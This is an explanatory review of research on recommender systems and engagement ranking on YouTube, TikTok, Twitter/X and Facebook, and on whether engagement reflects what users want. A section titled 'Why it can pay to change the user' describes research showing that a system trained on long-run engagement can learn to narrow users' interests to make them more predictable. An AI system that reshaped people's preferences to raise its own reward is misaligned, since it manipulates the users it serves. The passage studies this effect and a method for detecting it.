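When a user's feed fills with extreme videos, the recommender system may have narrowed it by itself in response to a passing interest. The user may instead have sought the videos out through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. Or both may have contributed, if the user kept picking the most extreme video on offer and the system kept recommending more like it.

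Viewing records alone can't show whether the system or the user narrows what the user watches, because they don't show what people would have watched without the recommendations. Bots can record what the system offers, but they have no preferences. A more useful test compares two accounts with the same history, where one keeps choosing as a real person did and the other accepts whatever the system suggests. The second account should end up with more extreme videos if the system does the narrowing, and drift back towards ordinary ones if the user does.

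If narrowing requires both the user's own choices and the system's recommendations, accepting every recommendation might have little effect, but the user would still watch extreme material less often if the system stopped recommending it. To test this, researchers would have to change what the system recommends, which outsiders usually can't do.

### Far-right videos on YouTube

For *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021), Whittaker, Looney and colleagues created three YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For a week, the accounts only visited the homepage. Then two of them began watching ten videos per visit. Seven of the ten were far-right for one account and apolitical for the other. The third account watched almost nothing. Two researchers classified the recommended videos, labelling them "extreme" only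 if they justified violence or dehumanised people.

The account that favoured far-right videos became twice as likely to see extreme ones. Extreme videos had a median position of fifth among the 18 recommendations, compared with tenth for moderate videos. Using the same design on Reddit, the researchers found no significant effect. On Gab, a small network with many far-right posts, they compared three ways of sorting posts and found that none significantly favoured extreme ones, although the "Popular" feed ranked fringe posts above moderate ones. Technical faults on Gab left them with only five sessions.

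The YouTube result is based on one account per condition and 85 extreme videos. It dates from January and February 2019, just as YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos. The account had subscribed to far-right channels and was programmed to choose their videos, so the experiment shows that YouTube responded to an existing interest, not that it would have created one.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), which used survey and browsing data from 1,181 people in 2020, suggests that most viewers of "alternative" and extremist channels were already interested in such material. Viewing was concentrated in a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for these channels. This is good evidence that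 users sought the videos out in 2020, but it can't rule out that earlier recommendations had contributed to their resentment.

### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came closer to comparing choosing videos with accepting recommendations. They used desktop viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 for 125 people, drawn from a panel of almost 88,000 Americans. The researchers deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are too rare to appear often in a random sample.

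For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Another always watched the top suggestion in the sidebar, and the remaining two picked at random from the sidebar or the homepage.

The researchers gave each channel a partisan score, with zero in the centre and positive numbers on the right. They then subtracted the average score of the videos a rule-following bot chose from the average score of the videos the person chose. In a hypothetical case where the person's 60 videos average 0.15 and the bot's average 0.06, the researchers would attribute the difference of 0.09 to the person's own preference.

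The differences were small for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the ones they had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

This seems to contradict Whittaker and colleagues, but the two studies use different baselines. Invented figures show how both could be right:

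| Who receives or chooses the videos | Far-right share |
|---|---|
| Recommendations to someone with no far-right history | 1% |
| Recommendations to someone with a far-right history | 10% |
| Videos the second person actually watches | 30% |

YouTube recommends ten times as many far-right videos to the second person as to the first. But the second person would see only a third as many far-right videos by following the recommendations as they would by choosing for themselves. YouTube also changed its system between the two studies, so some of the difference between their results may reflect that change.

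Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that consumption mostly reflects individual preferences. Their result is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations alone were not pushing people to the far right in this period. It is weaker evidence about the combined effect of recommendations and users' choices. The real viewers also saw recommendations in 2021 and 2022, and if they always clicked on the most partisan one, the method would attribute what they watched to their own preferences. The method also can't detect how earlier recommendations shaped those preferences.

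A second experiment tested how quickly far-right recommendations fade when a viewer stops watching far-right videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly if the bot had first watched 120 videos from the far-right history. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so a person who changes their habits gradually may see different results.

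### Narrowing on TikTok

TikTok plays one video after another, which gives users less choice than a list of suggestions. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots on the platform in the summer of 2024, each set up to favor gaming, food or both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags for a match with the bot's assigned topics. If they matched, the bot liked the video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise it skipped the video after 5 to 10% of its length.

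TikTok usually began favouring a bot's interest within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. This took an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Each bot was shown about 3,000 videos over about a week. Gaming made up 67% of the videos shown to gaming bots, and food made up 52% of those shown to food bots. For several gaming bots, only 2 to 4% of the videos were about food.

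But even the gaming bots continued to get about a third of their videos on other subjects. After TikTok had detected their interest, one more gaming video made little immediate difference. The next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time if the last one had been, and 67% of the time if it had not.

Bots that were shown more videos about their interest also saw a smaller variety of hashtags, which is partly expected because videos on the same subject share hashtags. Baumann and colleagues could not measure what a user without particular interests would see because TikTok removed their neutral bots.

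Gaming and food are harmless subjects. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested more contentious ones with 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. In the most informative condition, each account searched for and watched 25 videos on one polarising topic, then used the For You feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its topic and views, but it did the same with any cooking video that appeared. Each topic had eight accounts:

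| Topic | Videos on the topic, all accounts together | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | Cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then lost out to cooking after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed ahead of cooking, which made up about a quarter of the feed |

All of these feeds narrowed, most of them towards cooking videos. These are plentiful and popular, so an account that likes them gives TikTok an easy way to get engagement. Popularity can't be the whole explanation, because the leading hashtags on vaccines and US politics were used about as often as those on cooking. TikTok's rules against recommending misinformation may account for some of the difference, although the accounts that wanted pro-vaccine videos also ended up with cooking videos.

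The politics accounts mostly saw videos from the side they had started with, and the proportion did not rise over time. Accounts that started with videos from both sides saw mostly left-leaning ones, and that share grew slightly. Pecher and colleagues warn that this may reflect events in the United States at the time.

These numbers may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, while following its creator did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for accounts that were not bots. Both audits above used the website. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) instead tests the mobile app with cloned accounts. The clones share one history and then use different controls, such as the "Not Interested" button, so any lasting difference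 between them should come from the controls or from chance.

A bot also keeps liking gaming videos at the same rate, even after a thousand of them. Real users get bored, so their feeds may stop narrowing sooner than an audit with bots would suggest. Or they may become more interested over time, which bots can't reproduce.

### Why it can pay to change the user

If users' interests can change, a system trained to increase engagement over months can succeed either by learning to predict what people want or by showing them things that make their interests easier to predict.

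Suppose a user can be in one of two states. In the varied state she likes many subjects, and the system often guesses wrongly. In the narrow state she mostly wants one subject, and the system guesses well. At each visit it shows her ten videos, either on mixed subjects or on one theme. All numbers are invented:

| Her state | Feed | Videos she watches | State at the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
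| Varied | Mixed | 5 | Varied |
| Varied | One theme | 4 | Narrow with a chance of 25%, otherwise varied |
| Narrow | One theme | 7 | Narrow |

A system that considers only the current visit will show a varied user the mixed feed, because 5 is more than 4. Over 20 visits, that produces 100 views. If the system always shows one theme instead, she spends about four visits on average in the varied state and 16 in the narrow one:

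4 × 4 + 16 × 7 = 128 views

Over four visits, the themed feed gets slightly fewer expected views, 19.8 against 20, but its total is higher from the fifth visit onwards. If training gives the themed feed credit for views on later visits, the system will learn to show it without anyone instructing it to change her. The calculation leaves out whether she enjoys the extra videos or would have wanted her tastes to change.

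*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) named this kind of change. A "distributional shift" is a change in the data a system encounters, and it is "auto-induced" if the system's own predictions or behaviour caused it. The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent, as a system that considers only the current visit does. But changing the training method can reveal the incentive, and the system may then start to act on it.

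This could happen even on a platform whose model predicts only immediate reactions. If the company tests two sets of weights for a month and keeps the one that brings more visits, it is selecting for long-term effects and may choose weights that increase visits by changing users.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to detect unwanted shifts in users' preferences before a recommender goes live. The researchers train a model of how preferences change, use it to predict a new recommender's effect, and penalise the recommender if it moves preferences too far from those they define as safe. These reference points include the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. In simulations, the penalty kept users' preferences much closer to the reference points, both for systems that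 considered only the next choice and for those trained on long-run engagement.

Choosing the reference point is a value judgement. People's tastes change when they discover a new kind of music, and a penalty for any change would treat that as harm. The method must also infer preferences from behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check the inferences against.

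Both papers demonstrate the effect in simulated users. No published research has shown a deployed recommender learning to make people more predictable. The closest evidence is Luo and colleagues' sleep-reminder experiment, in which a short campaign raised overall platform use by 2.18% and had effects that lasted for weeks. But people designed that campaign, so it provides little evidence about what a recommender would learn to do by itself. A direct test would randomly assign users to a recommender trained for either immediate or long-run engagement, then measure whether their interests also narrowed outside the feed.

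### Clickbait and the German newspapers

Creators respond to ranking more deliberately than users do, because they can see their audience numbers and often earn money from them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites YouTube, where creators' income grows with their views, giving them a reason to make videos that rank highly. It describes a mathematical model in which the recommender and the users stay fixed while creators adapt to both. In this model, even subtle changes to the algorithm can alter what creators make.

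Twitter switched from a chronological to a ranked feed in March 2016. Jönköping University's *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024) summarises a study of the change by Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz, who compared German newspapers' tweets with the same papers' Facebook posts. Within 30 days of the switch, likes on the tweets rose by 20% and retweets by 15%. Sensationalist stories gained more than quality news, so ranking increased the reward for sensationalism. Outlets that were already popular gained most.

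The newspapers did not respond with more clickbait, meaning headlines that exaggerate or withhold information to get people to click. Jönköping University's *Fascinating discovery* (2021) describes a study by Garz and another co-author of more than 2 million posts and tweets by 37 German news outlets. They paid people to rate 40,000 of these messages and trained a classifier on the ratings. Clickbait on Twitter had been rising slightly while the feed was chronological. It did not increase when Twitter began testing ranking in 2015 or after the full switch.

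Twitter may have been too small to matter, since only 4% of Germans used it for news, compared with 25% for Facebook. The newspapers also had print income and reputations to protect. The data end in June 2017, so a slower change would not appear. The result gives good reason to doubt that ranking automatically produces clickbait, but it can't be extended to a YouTube creator whose whole income depends on recommendations.

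The study found that when clickbait on Facebook got more likes and shares, outlets posted more of it the next month. The effect was tiny at normal levels of engagement. For an outlet whose clickbait got an average of 4,712 likes and shares a month, doubling that figure would raise its predicted clickbait rate by about 0.07 percentage points.

Engagement rose with an outlet's share of clickbait up to about 21% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, then fell, presumably because disappointed readers became less willing to click. The outlets averaged only 5.9% on Facebook and 2.8% on Twitter, so most could have gained engagement by using more. They may have held back because of professional norms or because they didn't know where engagement peaked.

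Facebook's attempts to discourage clickbait had mixed results. A change in August 2014, based on reading time and reactions, had no visible effect on the trend in outlets' use of clickbait. In August 2016 Facebook introduced a classifier trained on headlines that people had identified as clickbait. Outlets' use of clickbait then began to decline, though it stayed above its level before the 2014 change.

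*The evolution of online news headlines* tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. As critics feared, headlines became longer, more negative and more like clickbait, at serious outlets as well as less reputable ones, according to the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*. Possible causes include tougher competition online, cheaper production and a general change in style. Ranked feeds may also have contributed, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the other causes. Political parties and publishers gave clearer testimony about ranking when they told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had rewarded divisive posts, though they had their own reasons to complain.

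### AI-generated content

Generative AI changes creators' incentives because it lets them make far more posts. Suppose a video has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $500 and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns 50 cents on average. Making such videos for $20 each would lose money on average, but at 10 cents each, 10,000 of them would bring an expected profit of $4,000. Systems that give new posts some trial impressions may unintentionally help creators who do this, because each upload gets another chance to be noticed.

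People call mass-produced, low-quality AI material "AI slop". *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) measured AI imagery in search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the top 30 results on TikTok contained it. More than 80% of this AI content came from accounts that specialised in producing it automatically, and only about half of the content carried an AI label. On Instagram, the researchers found just 13 posts with AI imagery.

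The study used search results because feeds depend too much on each user's behaviour. Its figures therefore show that AI content had become common in some prominent places on TikTok, but not how much of it people saw in For You. The figures also include all AI imagery, some of which may be well made.

*Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, a video-editing company, found that 59% of the videos TikTok showed new accounts were slop, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. This finding is weaker than the study's total of 10,742 videos suggests. According to PCWPlus' *A TikTok nagyrészt AI szemetet lapátol az új felhasználók elé*, those videos came from 20 popular categories, and Kapwing separately examined the first 500 videos shown to one new account. If the 59% comes from that account, it describes what TikTok showed a single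 user on whom it had almost no data. Someone who has used TikTok for years may see much less slop, or more.

Platforms encourage AI-generated material while also trying to control it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram pay its creators through their monetisation programmes and are building AI tools of their own. TikTok has also expanded automatic labelling, Pinterest has introduced filters, and YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has made "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026. The paper objects that recommenders leave much of the work of controlling this material to users, since they treat every like on an AI-generated video as a request for more. A user may like a video without realising AI made it, and bots can add likes too.

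None of these counts shows how AI-generated content affects other creators. Game-theoretic models predict that it can crowd out better work, particularly if AI improves poor content only slightly while making it much cheaper to produce. Testing this would require data on what human creators earned and published before and after AI content increased, ideally on platforms or subjects that it reached at different times. It is equally uncertain whether the spread of slop will change the kind of content people want, and *Why Slop Matters* (2026) lists this as a question for future research.

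## Whether engagement shows what people want

When someone likes an AI-generated video, the system shows her more of them, as though she had asked for them. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. People choose what they value.
2. Their choices show in their behaviour on the platform, such as clicks, replies and watch time.
3. An accurate prediction of how someone will behave towards a post therefore measures how much she will value it.

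Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Economists have usually trusted behaviour more, because people's answers often fail to predict what they do.

Both premises often hold. Someone who finishes forty videos about baking and skips every video about cars probably wants more baking. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, point out that news organisations also measure success by views and clicks.

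The first premise is weakest when people choose before they know what they are getting. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with good-looking but bland apples. Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, gives a simple model in which honest publishers pick the most clickable true headlines, while dishonest publishers pick the most clickable headlines whether or not they are true. The most clicked headlines will then be false more often than average, even if every reader would rather have the truth.

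Fear can also make engagement a poor guide to what people want. A father whose child has a fever may watch a video about meningitis to the end because he is afraid to stop. The platform records only that he finished it. He valued finding out whether his child was in danger, but he may not want six more like it that evening.

An angry reply is a problem for the second premise. A woman who writes "this is a lie" under a post chose to reply, and she may be glad she did. But she had already seen the post, so her reply doesn't show that she would have chosen to see it. People also engage for social reasons. Arcamona and colleagues note that someone may react to a post just to let another person know they have seen it.

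Better prediction does not solve these problems. Even a model that predicted every reply perfectly would count an angry reply the same as a friendly one, unless someone had trained it to tell them apart.

### An impulsive and a deliberate self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she hopes someone will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

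In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item in the feed, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there.

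Four numbers describe the user and her feed:

- v is the average value of an item while the deliberate self is still interested.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. At first the deliberate self is interested, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her and each one costs her W, but she can leave only when an item fails to hold the impulsive self. On average, this gives:

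session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 90%. The deliberate self then wants ten items on average, each with a net gain of 0.5. The first four rows of the table change only p. In the last row, p is zero and q is about 93%, so the posts hold her deliberate interest for longer.

| Feed | Items she wants | Extra items on impulse | Session length | Net value to her |
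|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| p = 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| p = 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| p = 90% | 10 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 5 − 9 = −4 if she came |
| Better posts, p = 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

When the feed becomes more moreish, her sessions grow from 10 items to 14, but their value to her falls from 5 to 1. When the posts get better instead, her sessions also grow to 14 items, but their value rises to 7. A company that records only session length cannot tell these two feeds apart.

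She will accept sessions of at most 15 items, at a p of about 83%, where their net value to her is zero. If the company makes them any longer, she quits. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to nothing, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

Moreish posts are not always bad for the user in this model, because they may also be better. Suppose the average post is worth 1.7 when p is 50% and 1.82 when p is 80%. The value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 before falling to 4.2, while sessions get longer throughout, so engagement is a good guide to value only at first.

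Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform cares only about its users' well-being, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed or advertising. But the model shows only that engagement can differ from value, and nobody has measured p or q for a real feed. The model also treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, and someone who scrolls for fun after work could reasonably object.

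*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar split in an experiment with real people. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but with the second kind they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Since the impulsive choices brought some enjoyment, the model's assumption that the extra items are worthless is too strong.

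### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranked feed gives people what they say they want. The researchers surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet made them feel about each political side.

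The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
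| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so engagement gave some indication of their preferences. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, because Twitter tests how its rankings affect whether users return. Participants reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

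The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So ranking by stated preference may produce a calmer feed partly by giving people more of what they already agree with.

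That result could change if people had more tweets to choose from. Each person had only about 20, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and polite tweets from the other side may have been rare among them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. The study also covers a single moment. Ranking partly shapes even a chronological feed, since people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so the long-run effect of ranking may be larger than this comparison shows.

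### Likes, reposts and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues compared the values expressed in X's feed with users' general values, instead of asking users about individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected posts from their For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You.

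They ranked each user's values by importance and compared this ranking with the order in which For You favoured them. A correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values For You favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
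| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (average correlation +0.30). Among those accounts' posts, the For You feed favoured ones expressing values that users held less strongly (average correlation −0.15). It favoured posts expressing tradition and obedience to rules, and disfavoured posts about caring and concern for others.

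Likes and reposts can't easily explain this, because both matched users' values fairly well. The researchers suspect replies, which X weighted far more heavily than likes. They suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, X then shows them more such posts, and they reply again. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the Stanford institute HAI, reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim is broader than the paper's findings, since replies made up only 6.8% of engagement.

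The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers had 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65. The correlations for replies are also close to zero. Nikita Bier's admission that X's reply prediction had fed people ragebait makes the explanation more plausible, but it does not explain why Democrats fared worse. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know whether the cause was the amount of right-wing content on X or a difference in how people react to it (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The paper gives some support to the first possibility, because the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better.

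The partisan gap is better supported. In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. For You therefore seems to have worked against Democrats' values and been roughly neutral towards Republicans' values. But values are an indirect measure of what people want to see. Someone who cares about the environment may want to read posts by people who don't, perhaps to find out what they are planning.

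### Young adults as feed designers

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged significantly more with posts from such sources.

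In interviews, 20 of the participants, aged 19 to 24, each built a feed from 15 posts. These feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by the posts' original engagement on Facebook, and participants found them more satisfying. They overlapped with the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their mix of political views was about as wide as the engagement feed's, whereas the feed based on stated preferences in Milli and colleagues' study lost opposing views.

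This does not settle the disagreement, because each participant ranked posts as a designer for one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. People may choose a balanced mix of posts for a stranger that they would not choose for themselves. The 15 posts were also balanced by design.

The study can't show how common the gap between words and behaviour is either, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who did not have one. Their test was also easy to meet, since a person had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. An equal split of the ten coins among eight posts would give each 1.25, so one coin is hardly a rejection. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more.

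### Hiding toxic posts

If people engage with hostile posts they don't want, removing those posts might reduce engagement without making anyone worse off. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on engagement in 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension filtered what a randomly chosen group of these users saw. It hid posts and comments that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would find toxic, meaning roughly rude or disrespectful. These made up about 7% of what the platforms tried to show the group.

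Time on Facebook fell by 9% and time on YouTube by 7%, while the change on Twitter was not statistically significant. The number of ads Facebook offered fell by 27%. People spent more time on other websites, particularly social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

Under the argument from revealed preference, these people lost something they wanted. To check this, the researchers showed posts to another 4,120 people and let them click through to the comments. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click. The researchers also asked each person how much money they would need to read similar posts in a future task. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, so they may have clicked more on something they liked less. Swearing hardly changed the payment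 people asked for, and they found a post with swearing more entertaining than a clean version.

The effect on people's welfare is therefore mixed and seems to depend on the kind of toxicity. In the May 2026 revision of their abstract, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the effect on curiosity and engagement but no longer mention welfare.

Cunningham found an early draft's results odd because engagement fell so much relative to the amount of content hidden, and was not convinced that unequal dropout had been ruled out as an explanation. The 2025 version reports no significant difference in dropout between the groups. The effect is still surprisingly large. The extension hid 4.9% of Facebook content, but the amount Facebook offered people, including the hidden items, fell by 23%.

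Some people do appear to seek out toxic posts. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use of the app by 35%, but users with the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The drop in use is weak evidence that people wanted toxic posts, because a random feed is also worse at finding cricket or music for people who like them.

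### The case for engagement signals

People who have worked on these systems object that critics are describing a feed that no platform runs. Arcamona and colleagues write that engagement is one signal among many, alongside survey answers and a post's age and topic. Instagram also refuses to recommend some sensationalist posts, however much engagement they get. This is a good reason not to assume that a result from Twitter applies to Instagram. But Milli and colleagues tested the feed Twitter actually ran, with whatever other signals it used, and people still disliked its choice of political tweets.

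Cunningham's defence is that companies use engagement to increase retention, meaning that people keep coming back over the long run, and would accept less engagement in return for more retention. In experiments, feeds ranked by engagement typically have 1 to 9% more daily users in the long run than chronological feeds. Returning is better evidence of value than clicking, because people have more time to think before opening an app than before tapping on a headline. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the deliberate self decides whether to return. Yet the user in the example returns whether a session is worth 1 or 7 to her, so retention shows only that she prefers the feed to staying away. People may also return to a feed they dislike because their friends or customers are there.

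Stated preferences also have problems, because few people answer surveys and the wording of the questions affects the results. According to Cunningham, platforms often try several questions and keep the one whose answers best match their internal measures of quality, which is how they end up asking whether a post is "good for the world". He adds that companies are often disappointed to find that users quite like material the companies consider offensive.

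People may also give answers that make them look good. This is a serious problem for Kim and colleagues, whose participants explained their choices to an interviewer. It is less serious for Milli and colleagues, whose participants were willing to ask for tweets attacking the other side, which people wouldn't do if they only wanted to look good. The finding that ranking selected angrier and more hostile tweets doesn't depend on stated preferences, and the researchers got similar results when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

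Companies' own experiments also count against treating engagement as a direct measure of what people want. Cunningham reports that when Facebook demoted high-click posts such as clickbait, people usually became more likely to keep using Facebook. Demoting offensive or highly partisan posts often had the opposite effect, so the evidence that people would be happier without those is much weaker. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, which suggests that clicks and watch time miss some of what people want from a feed.

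## What experiments show about ranked feeds and political views

Companies test whether a new ranking keeps people coming back, but those tests show little about the political effects of ranked feeds. A ranking can change which political posts people see, what they do on the platform, and what they believe, and evidence of one change is not evidence of the others. If a woman's feed fills up with posts from a party she dislikes, counting those posts won't show whether she scrolls past them, replies angrily to each one, or gradually adopts the party's view on crime.

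### Which accounts gain visibility

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) used this group as a baseline for how widely politicians' tweets spread. As an invented example, if a party's tweets reached 10,000 of every million users with a ranked feed and 8,000 with a chronological one, its amplification would be 25%.

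"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" found that the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The feed also favoured right-leaning news sources. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about exposure, and some of the researchers worked for Twitter, which had little to gain from the finding. But the study measured only reach, so it does not show whether the extra exposure changed anyone's mind.

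In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues investigated why right-leaning accounts do better. They used the ranked and chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from each participant in February 2023, less than four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 each account reached.

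Musk reached 94 of them in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The Associated Press fell from 52 to 12 and the New York Times from 56 to 23. Most of the biggest losers were news organisations, while many of the biggest winners were right-leaning commentators. Right-leaning accounts made up 14% of the accounts in Democrats' ranked feeds, compared with the 7% expected from the accounts those Democrats followed.

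The researchers then analysed 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. Accounts tended to gain visibility if they posted more "agitating" tweets, meaning tweets that a language model judged to be stirring up conflict, or if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them. Right-leaning accounts had an advantage on both counts. On average, 30% of their tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics had played no part, and with 28 left-leaning accounts, about half as many as expected.

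After controlling for these and other differences, Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained visibility because of their behavior, not their politics. This goes slightly beyond their results, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the same controls. Musk's replies may also have been a result of visibility rather than a cause, since his own ranked feed may already have been showing him the accounts he replied to. Even if behavior explains the difference in exposure, the difference remains. If a ranking rewards tweets that start fights, the side that posts more of them will get more visibility, even if the code contains nothing about parties.

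### Switching off ranking on Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of how ranked feeds affect beliefs took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23 and compared them with volunteers who kept the ranked one.

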